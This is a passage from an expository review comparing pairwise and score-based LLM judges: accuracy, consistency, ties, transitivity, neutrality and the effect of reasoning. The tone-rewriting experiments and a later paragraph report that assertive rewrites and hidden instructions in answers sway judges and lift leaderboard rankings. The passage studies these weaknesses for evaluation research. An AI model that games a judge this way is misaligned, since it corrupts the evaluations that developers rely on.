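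The pairwise system's top picks were also closer in subject to other papers at the conference, which suggests a bias against novel topics. It accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%. Zhang and colleagues compared these tendencies with human decisions but not with the scoring method, so they may come from GPT-4o mini rather than the pairwise format.

The selections differed considerably despite their similar citation averages. The pairwise method accepted 41% of the papers that the human reviewers had accepted, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included 31%.

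*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) revisits this question using human scores as the reference. It attributes the advantage of comparison to where the scores fall rather than to a better order, and reports that the advantage disappears at each method's own base rate. This probably doesn't explain all of the gap in citations, because a different cut-off can correct for scores that are all too high but can't separate papers with the same score.

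### Two answers, two grades

Unlike individual scoring, pairwise comparison shows the judge a second answer and makes it choose between the two. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested only the effect of seeing a second answer. Its judges graded chatbot answers in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and fit with the local culture. A judge saw either one answer or two answers to the same prompt. Either way, it gave each answer its own grade and never had to choose a winner.

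The table averages the results of eight judges, from small open models such as Qwen3-4B to o3 and GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 for matching the human grades, with all five grades counting equally. The last column shows how often a judge's grades for two answers led to the same result (a win for one answer or a tie) as the human grades.

| What the judge saw | Macro-F1 | Correct win or tie |
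|---|---|---|
| One answer, no rubric | 22.3 | 39.1% |
| One answer and a rubric | 26.5 | 41.5% |
| One answer, a rubric and three graded examples | 30.6 | 41.7% |
| Two answers, no rubric | 35.2 | 55.8% |
| Two answers and a rubric | 35.9 | 56.8% |

Showing the judge a second, ungraded answer helped more than the rubric and the graded examples together. Every judge improved on both measures. Reading two answers side by side can therefore make the grade for each one more accurate, so a developer who needs grades for a cut-off can still benefit from comparison.

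The design favours this result because the human annotators also saw both answers when they graded them. A judge that sees both may match their grades better for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when the format matched the way people had labelled the data.

### Ties and real mistakes

Pairwise comparison is sometimes more accurate than individual scoring, mainly because individual scores tie. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether judges can tell when a chatbot makes appropriate use of what it knows about a user. Each of 403 pairs contained a good answer and a flawed one. Across five judges, scores from 1 to 5 put the good answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and put the flawed answer ahead in only about 1%. Pairwise comparison picked the good answer 89.0% of the time.

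Breaking the ties at random would have made scoring right about 81% of the time and cut pairwise comparison's lead from 26 points to 8. When the scores differed, they were right 98% of the time. A program could therefore score everything first and compare only the items that tie, which would avoid most of the pairwise calls.

The advantage can also appear in rankings with few exact ties. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six open models to predict the difficulty of questions from two US medical licensing exams. Each model rated every question once from 0 to 100 and compared it with at least 40 others, in both orders. The reference difficulties came from real examinees' results, so they resembled neither the ratings nor the comparisons.

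Pairwise comparison gave a higher rank correlation than individual scoring in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.424 with pairwise comparison and 0.349 with individual scoring on one exam, and 0.439 and 0.411 on the other.

The full set of comparisons took about 40 calls per question, while a rating took one. Xiong and colleagues also tried smaller sets. With at most five comparisons per question (about five calls), comparing pairs still did better than rating in 9 of the 12 combinations. The extra calls therefore explain only part of the difference, although a fairer test would have used the average of five ratings.

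Lawyers also judge more accurately when they compare answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment from *JudgmentBench* in which practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three known levels of quality. Their pairwise verdicts recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. GPT-5.4 also followed the lawyers' order more closely when it compared pairs. On US law exams, however, a pairwise judge given the rubric was only as accurate as scoring with the rubric.

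### Where scoring did better

Political scientists often need to place texts on a scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested pairwise comparison and individual scoring on three such tasks. The tasks were to measure how much fear about immigration survey answers expressed, how negative adverts from the 2008 US Senate elections were, and where statements by members of Congress fell between factual questions and grandstanding.

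For individual scoring, the judge scored each item from 1 to 9, and a program calculated the expected score. For pairwise comparison, the judge saw each pair in different orders, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the averaged verdicts into a ranking. The table shows Spearman's rho between each method's ranking and the human ranking when the prompts included five worked examples.

| Judge | Immigration fear: pairs / scores | Negative adverts: pairs / scores | Grandstanding: pairs / scores |
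|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.61 |

Individual scoring was better in ten of these twelve cases and tied in the other two. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but most of those on grandstanding are not. The human ranking itself came from pairwise comparisons, so if matching the human format were the main influence, pairwise comparison should have done better here.

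Scoring did worse than pairwise comparison when Licht and colleagues used the single number the judge wrote instead of the expected score, because the written numbers bunched at a few points. This may also explain much of the disagreement with studies that favour pairs, since most of them compare pairwise verdicts with written scores. The expected score helped little with Llama-3.3-70B, which put nearly all its probability on one number, so its scores on the adverts stayed bunched.

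The pairwise method also needed between 20 and 39 times as many calls as scoring across the three tasks. The immigration task, for example, had 334 texts and 6,489 pairs, which makes 12,978 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Doubling the number of pairs on that task made little difference, so a shortage of comparisons doesn't seem to explain why the pairwise method did worse.

Rank correlation ignores how far apart texts are. With Qwen2.5-72B and five examples, pairwise comparison matched the distances in human judgments more closely than individual scoring did on two of the three tasks. A researcher who wants to know how much more negative adverts became, and not just which advert was more negative, might still prefer pairwise comparison.

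Pairwise comparisons were also useful as training data. DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model, trained on 2,000 human comparisons of congressional statements and then scored new statements one at a time. Its rho was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the best prompted model. People can therefore compare pairs once and have a small model score each new text in a single call.

### Swaying the verdict with tone

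A judge may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested which format makes this more likely. They recorded which answer the judge preferred in each of a set of pairs from MT-Bench. Then they told o3-mini to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, but to keep its facts, numbers and any errors. The judge evaluated the pair again, and a change of preference counted as a flip.

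| Judge | Flips with scoring | Flips with pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, about 35% for pairs and 9% for scores. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. Jeong, Park and colleagues also found in *The Comparative Trap* that pairwise comparison strengthens a judge's preference for long answers and an authoritative tone.

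These flips aren't all mistakes. MT-Bench asks open-ended questions, and a clearer or more confident rewrite may be a better answer to some of them. There was also no neutral rewrite for comparison, so it's unclear how many flips would occur with any change of wording. A low flip rate could also mean that scoring is too coarse to reflect changes of any kind.

A second experiment addresses most of these objections. Each prompt set three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the judges were told to consider only those rules. One answer followed all three rules and the other broke at least one. When the two answers had the same tone, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could identify the better one through either pairwise comparison or individual scoring. When the worse answer was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if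 that answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring accuracy hardly changed. Since individual scoring did detect the broken rules, its resistance to tone wasn't just a failure to pick up differences between answers.

Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard. These chatbots climbed well up the ranking when it was based on pairwise verdicts, but moved less when it was based on scores.

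### What might reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement comes from the quality of the scoring method. A judge with a vague rubric and no reference answer has to decide what a 6 means, while a second answer gives it something to compare against. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tested judges on websites built by AI, found that comparing pairs was clearly more accurate than grading each website alone. Yes-or-no checks worked much better than a general rating scale for individual grades, but the choice made little difference for pairs. In *MENLO*, too, a rubric raised the average macro-F1 by about 4 points when answers were judged singly, but by less than 1 point when two were judged together.

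A reference answer can help in the same way. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding one to the scoring prompt raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were already more accurate than the open models, gained less (80.0% to 81.7%). Good anchors narrow the gap between the formats but don't always close it. Even with rubrics, the *MENLO* judges identified the winner or a tie correctly 15 percentage points more often when they saw both answers together.

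Splitting the task into smaller checks may work better than either comparing pairs or scoring each answer alone. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, had three Gemini models judge whether Romanian and English answers stuck to their source and whether they addressed the question. Comparing pairs was more accurate than scoring in 7 of 12 tests, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1. With 100 pairs per test, many of those differences could be chance. For sticking to the source, checking each claim in an answer separately beat both formats in all six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 96% agreement with people in Romanian this way, compared with 86% for scoring and 85% for comparing pairs.

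How close the two answers are in quality also matters, but it can favour either format. Pairwise comparison can separate answers that tie on a coarse scale, as it did in Landesberg's test with GPT-5. Its accuracy there was 94.1% when the reference gap between the answers was large and 66.3% when it was small, which is still more useful than a tie.

When two answers are equally good, a judge model comparing them often picks a winner anyway. In the formatting experiment, when both answers followed every rule, Tripathi and colleagues' four judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In pairwise comparison, the same judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed one. Yagubyan found something similar with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The average scores of the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which could be chance,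 yet the judges kept picking winners. Tone can easily decide the winner in such cases. Pairwise comparison therefore works best when the items really differ in quality, even slightly, but a developer usually can't tell in advance whether they do.

The strength of the judge only partly explains which method is more accurate. In tests that vary how much the judge reasons first, small models often judge better by scoring. But all eight judges in *MENLO*, weak and strong, graded better when they saw two answers together, and both small and large models did well with expected scores in the social-science study. Extra comparisons don't make up for a weak judge. On one of the medical exams, going from 5 comparisons per question to 40 raised Gemma 3 27B's correlation only from 0.158 to 0.174.

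Stronger judges reduce the known faults of both formats. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that cheap models strongly favoured longer answers in pairwise verdicts, while frontier models did not. Tripathi and colleagues used open models from 2024 as judges, so their 35% flip rate may be too high for the best current models. Scoring improves too. In the medical study, a single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 had a correlation with real difficulty of 0.443 on one exam and 0.488 on the other, close to the 0.447 and 0.494 reached by the best combinations of pairwise verdicts and other signals from open models. Xiong and colleagues didn't ask Claude to compare pairs, so the study doesn't show whether it would have done better that way.

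The choice also depends on whether the writer of an answer can take advantage of the judge. The medical exam questions and campaign adverts were not written to please a language model. A chatbot on a leaderboard, or a model that learns from a judge's verdicts, may gain from an assertive style, and pairwise comparison rewarded that style more than scoring did. Scoring is vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation. *SoK* reports that instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on average against graders that used a rubric. It also cites a test in which pairwise ranking resisted stock phrases designed to raise a grade better than absolute scoring did. Neither format resists every kind of attack, so a developer who expects manipulation has to test the chosen format against the attacks they consider likely.

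## Does the same model give the same ranking in different formats?

Two formats contradict each other when a judge gives answer A a higher individual score than answer B but prefers B in a pairwise comparison. *TrustJudge* also counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a contradiction.

A judge can contradict itself without changing its opinion. Suppose an engineer could read a judge's exact opinion of sky answers A and B, on a scale from 1 to 10, before the judge wrote anything.

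| Cause | Exact opinion of A and B | Written scores | Verdict on the pair | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 8.4 and 7.6 | 8 and 8 | A wins | Equal scores, but a winner |
| A tie | 8.6 and 8.4 | 9 and 8 | Tie | Unequal scores, but no winner |
| A forced choice | 8.6 and 8.4 | 9 and 8 | B wins | A scores higher, but B wins |

In the last row, rounding turns a gap of 0.2 into a whole point. The prompt doesn't allow a tie, so a slight bias towards the answer in second position is enough to make B the winner. Contradictions like this mostly involve close answers, and Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts on those do little harm to a ranking.

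### How often scores and comparisons conflict

*TrustJudge* (ICLR 2026) measured these conflicts on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.32% of cases.

Transitivity failed in 15.22% of sets of five answers and 7.23% of sets of four. A set counts as a failure if even one trio of its answers is inconsistent. Five answers contain ten trios, so the failure rate per trio would be only about 1.6% if failures were independent. Most failures involved ties rather than full cycles, as in Zeng and colleagues' search data.

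To make scores more consistent with pairwise comparisons, the judge scores each answer on a 100-point scale. A program then calculates the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts it back to the original range. Two answers that would both have received a 4 might now get 4.1 and 3.8, which is consistent with a comparison that favours the first.

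This cut the conflicts from 23.32% to 14.89%. Averaging on the original 5-point scale alone reduced them to 17.08%, so the finer scale contributed less. Part of the drop comes from the definition, because equal scores always count as a conflict when the judge picks a winner in the pairwise comparison. Even breaking tied scores at random would remove half of those conflicts, though it would create new ones wherever the judge had called a pair equal in both formats. Expected scores do better than random choice, since they were higher for the better answer in about 70% of the ties that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested.

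The remedy for comparisons also uses probabilities. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program adds up the probability of each outcome:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B shown first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Counting only the verdicts gives a tie, with one win for each answer, but the sums make A the winner. Using the sums reduced transitivity failures in sets of five from 15.22% to 4.40%. Breaking ties at random would work less well, because if all three pairs in a trio are tied, three coin tosses produce a cycle one time in four. Another method measures how well the model predicts the text of the two answers in each order, and keeps the verdict from the order it predicts better. For sets of four, the failure rate was 2.18% with this method and 1.94% with the sums.

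| Judge | Conflicts between scores and comparisons, before / after | Transitivity failures in sets of five, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% / 29.15% | 54.69% / 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% / 23.75% | 37.03% / 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% / 14.89% | 15.22% / 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% / 22.60% | 24.33% / 6.01% |

Even with both remedies, the best of the four judges gave conflicting results on about one pair in seven. The conflicts that finer scores don't remove could come from random variation or from a real difference in what the judge favours in each format. All four judges date from 2024, and newer ones may conflict less.

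### Winners without a clear gap in scores

In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini usually picked a winner between two answers, even though the prompt allowed ties and their mean scores for the answers over 50 runs differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively. The winner often changed between runs, and 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the same model's majority verdict. This flip rate averaged 23.6% on the 15 least stable questions, which were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning, and 2.9% on the other 14.

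Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison can amplify differences that don't exist, but the data support only the weaker claim that it can amplify small differences. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. With 50 scores per answer, this noise alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.10 points between two equally good answers. The observed gaps are about two and nearly four times as large, so at least some of the answers did differ slightly in the judges' own scores. Yagubyan found no significant difference between the two sets of answers overall, but that can happen if one set is better on some questions and worse on others.

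A single score per answer would hide such small differences, and a single comparison can easily get them wrong. Yagubyan therefore recommends running each comparison at least 10 times at temperature zero, rising to 20 for published results and 50 for leaderboards or decisions about releasing a model. Three runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 unstable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and reaching 95% took more than 50.

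The study's main limitation is that both judges came from OpenAI, so the flip rates and the number of runs may not apply to other providers' models. Yagubyan recommends using judges from at least two providers for important tests.

### Noise, or a different preference?

One explanation for contradictions between formats is that the judge has a single preference and each format measures it with some noise. If so, finer scales and repeated runs should make the formats agree more, as finer scores did in *TrustJudge*. Landesberg's result with GPT-5 also fits this explanation, because direct comparison usually recovered a correct preference that tied scores had hidden. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea by fitting one set of preferences, plus a term for random lapses, to a model's choices across fifteen economic tests.

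The other explanation is that the preference depends on how the judge is asked. A judge may weigh the differences between two answers when it sees them together, but weigh how well an answer meets the request when it sees only one. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reported something like this in people, whose ratings and rankings of the same answers sometimes conflicted. In one case, the people who ranked the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Tripathi and colleagues' experiments support this explanation for language models, because an assertive tone changed far more comparisons than scores. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't remove that effect, since it pushes the verdicts in one direction.

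The direction of the contradictions can help separate the two explanations. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes how economists study the same problem in people. Some people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher value on the riskier one. Researchers count these cases and the opposite ones, where someone chooses the riskier bet but values the safer one more. If one kind is much more common, the question may be changing the preference, although noise can also cause an imbalance. A total conflict rate like 23.32% can't reveal an imbalance because it combines both directions.

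### Questions with no agreed answer

When people disagree about the answer, the format may help to create the opinion it reports. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. They tested five models in four roles:

- As an answerer, the model took a side or called the question debatable.
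- As a pairwise judge, it compared two short answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie.
- As a scoring judge, it gave each of those answers a score from 0 to 10. Equal scores counted as neutral.
- In the debate role, two copies of the model argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 questions of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

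| Model | Answerer | Pairwise judge | Scoring judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% | 6% | 34% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22% | 19% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 1% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 27% | 39% | 66% |

All five models were far more likely to take a side when they compared answers than when they answered the question themselves. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to appear neutral when they answer, and that this neutrality disappears when they act as judges. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that forced choices can reveal preferences that a model's usual caution hides, but warns that these preferences can be unstable.

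But the answerer and the judge have different tasks. The answerer gives an opinion on live music, while the judge compares two pieces of writing, and one can be better written even if neither side is right. GPT-4o's verdicts on one-word answers suggest that the writing mattered a great deal. When the two answers were only "yes" and "no", it declared a tie on 99% of the questions of taste, compared with 22% for full answers. These ties don't prove that GPT-4o had no opinion, because a bare "yes" contains little to judge. On stories about who or what caused an event, it still chose between one-word answers about two thirds of the time.

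Equal scores don't necessarily mean that a judge is neutral, because it can give two well-argued answers an 8 while agreeing with only one of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions about the same kind of causal stories, it called the question debatable only 22% of the time, but when it judged answers for both sides, it gave them the same score 79% of the time.

The options in the prompt also affect the answer. On questions where sources on the web conflict, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the prompt offered a neutral option and 31% when it didn't. Answer length may have an effect too, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short and long answers.

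*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a neutral option on 24 models. For each model, it compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. One came from asking the model which of two values mattered more, and the other from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. Without a neutral option, agreement between the two rankings varied widely from model to model.

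Agreement rose when Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions and excluded those answers. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This fits the idea of one noisy preference, because forcing a choice had mixed weak preferences with strong ones. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to near zero or below for many models. This drop is weaker evidence of changing values than it seems, because many models gave so many neutral answers that few choices were left to build a ranking from.

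### Can one order explain a model's choices?

Both explanations can also apply to pairwise comparison alone. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether a single order with random noise could explain a model's choices. They tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model repeatedly compared every pair in a set of 50 items, using four versions of the prompt and seeing each pair in both orders. For one set, the model chose the funnier of two jokes. For another, it chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Two other sets had right answers, with US cities compared by population and radioactive isotopes by half-life.

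If one order and independent noise explain the choices, the probabilities have to follow a rule. When A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time,

P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Small violations can occur by chance, so Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from the single order that best fitted each model's data and measured the typical size of the violations in the simulations. The models' actual violations were larger in nearly every case, even with the wording and presentation order fixed. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

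Several consistent orders can produce a cycle like this. Suppose a model uses the orders A B C, B C A and C A B equally often. A then beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time, although none of the three orders contains a cycle. Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for this:

P(i beats j) = Σk πk × [αk/2 + (1 − αk) × Pk(i beats j)]

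Here πk is how often the model uses order k, αk is how often it picks at random while using that order, and Pk is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for that order. The next table shows how many orders the fit found, giving less weight to rarely used ones.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
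| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

To check that the extra orders weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues predicted the choices on pairs they had left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single order did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

These results are evidence against a single order with simple noise, but they don't show that a model holds several sets of values. City populations have right answers, and it still took about two orders to describe GPT-OSS-20B's choices there. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values. The mixture also doesn't explain every violation. The fit found only one order for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, yet its choices broke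 the rule more than chance would predict. Noise that affects several items together could be responsible, and Chawla and colleagues say their method can't distinguish it from a mixture of orders.

### When scores change but the order doesn't

Changing the format can change the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 to 50. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, they gave strong ratings even to small amounts. On the fitted curves, making a gain ten times as large multiplied its rating by only about 1.5. When they rated all the amounts in one prompt, the same increase multiplied the rating by more than nine.

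Both curves rise with the amount of money, so they put the outcomes in the same order. The difference between them matters when a decision depends on the size of the scores. When each amount was rated in a separate prompt, eight of nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. A program that added up such ratings could favour a bet with equal chances of winning or losing £10, although the bet gains nothing on average. With all the amounts in one prompt, the imbalance disappeared for GPT-5-nano and slightly reversed for Kimi K2.5.

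The imbalance also largely disappeared when the models chose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. Their own ratings didn't reliably predict those choices better than the sums of money did. These results are evidence that the strength of a preference depends on the question, even where the order stays the same.

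## Does reasoning before the answer improve the judgment?

Chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a judge writes before its answer, comes in two kinds. In the older kind, the prompt asks an ordinary model for a short explanation first, which usually adds a few sentences. In the newer kind, developers train a model to work through problems at length before it replies, and it may write thousands of words before a one-word verdict. The training problems mostly have answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code, so it isn't obvious that the skill carries over to judging. Many of these models let users switch the reasoning off and compare the same model with and without it.

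In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found no significant gain from adding chain-of-thought to the prompt. They needed a judge to rank research proposals, so they tested several models on pairs of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, all rewritten as proposals. Each pair contained one accepted and one rejected paper, and the model had to pick the accepted one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. The result is now dated and is weak evidence about models trained to reason.

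### Gains where there are steps to check

Small models can be much better judges when they reason at length than when they answer immediately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The models judged every pair in both orders, and the prompt was the same with reasoning on or off. The paper also tested ways of helping the judge without reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model (4 billion parameters) with each method, and the computation each method needed relative to the plain prompt.

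| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

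Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points while using less than twice the computation. Most of the gain came from mathematics, code and hard chat questions. Easy chat questions left almost no room for improvement. For safety, a rubric that spelled out what counts as a proper refusal worked better than reasoning, probably because the judge has to apply a policy that it can't work out by itself.

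The two smaller models, with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, also gained about 10 points on average. The smallest still wasn't usable, because even with reasoning it chose the better answer less than half the time on hard chat and safety, which is worse than chance.

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts more consistent. When the answers swapped places, its verdict stayed the same in 91% of cases with reasoning, compared with 83% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the verdict stayed the same in 83% of cases with reasoning, compared with 74% without.

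*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Again the judge chose between two answers, and the largest gains were in mathematics and coding. Questions about knowledge and safety showed small gains or losses.

Their reading of individual cases suggests why. Checking a proof or a program means going through its steps, which a judge that has to answer at once can't do. On a question of simple fact, the judge either knows the answer or doesn't, so the two modes usually agreed. When reasoning did harm, the judge had widened the task and brought in irrelevant considerations.

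The possible gain from reasoning also shrank as the models grew, because the larger ones were already more accurate without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a program to decide, for each comparison, whether reasoning was worth the extra computation.

Reasoning doesn't always help a model judge mathematics, however. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small language models a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Thirteen models were tested both with ten tokens to answer and with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on mathematics, but reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge rose from 71% to 95% on one set of pronoun questions.

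Unlike in RewardBench, the judges here had a reference answer. Marking a mathematics problem was therefore mostly a matter of comparing two final results, and further reasoning mainly gave the judges a chance to change a right verdict to a wrong one. The prompt for quick verdicts also told the judges to look only at the final answer, which determined whether a solution counted as correct, so part of the advantage of quick verdicts could come from that instruction. Across all tasks, seven judges did better with reasoning and six did better without it.

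### What a short explanation does to a score

All of these tests asked for one of two verdicts. Scores can behave differently, as Wang, Zhang and Choi found. They asked GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B (a small model built for judging) to score answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a brief explanation. The judge was given either a single answer or two answers to score together. They then calculated each answer's expected score, weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, and checked whether the better answer scored higher.

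The judges did better without an explanation in 30 of the 40 cases, which cover four judges, two ways of scoring and five test sets. The next table shows accuracy with and without an explanation, first for answers scored one at a time and then for judges that chose between two answers.

| Judge | Scores, RewardBench: with / without | Scores, MT-Bench: with / without | Choice, RewardBench: with / without | Choice, MT-Bench: with / without |
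|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% / 88.0% | 83.6% / 83.2% | 88.6% / 90.5% | 87.3% / 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% / 79.3% | 78.7% / 81.5% | 74.2% / 68.6% | 80.0% / 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% / 72.1% | 62.6% / 74.0% | 63.9% / 59.1% | 73.5% / 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% / 75.2% | 72.1% / 81.6% | 69.7% / 48.8% | 75.4% / 33.4% |

The explanation makes the judgment worse because it narrows the spread of probabilities over the possible scores. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation on the 9-point scale was about 0.8 of a point without an explanation and 0.3 with one (0.103 and 0.039 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1). Once the judge has written that an answer is good but a little short, almost all the probability goes to one score, and the probabilities no longer reflect the uncertainty that was there before the explanation.

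That doubt is useful for ranking. Suppose a judge scores the sky answers A and B without explaining anything. It gives A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives B an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9. The expected scores are 8.4 and 8.2, so A comes first. If the judge instead writes an explanation first, calls both answers accurate but brief, and gives each an 8, the slight preference for A is lost. With a different explanation, B might have come first.

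The data fit this account better than the idea that explaining simply makes a judge worse. For individual scores on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used expected scores. When they used only the likeliest score and ignored the other probabilities, the gain was 1.4 points, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.1. Most of the information lost by explaining is therefore available only from the probabilities.

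Averaging a model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases across all the formats, with and without explanations. The gain was especially large for individual scores on mathematics and code without explanations, where GPT-4o rose from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 64.8% to 81.9%.

Many of the 30 cases out of 40 come from the three small judges, though. GPT-4o's spread of scores narrowed more than Llama's, yet its accuracy on individual scores changed by less than a point on either benchmark, and it did better with the explanation on three of the five test sets. So a narrower spread doesn't always mean a worse ranking. A strong judge may gain enough from reasoning first to make up for the lost detail.

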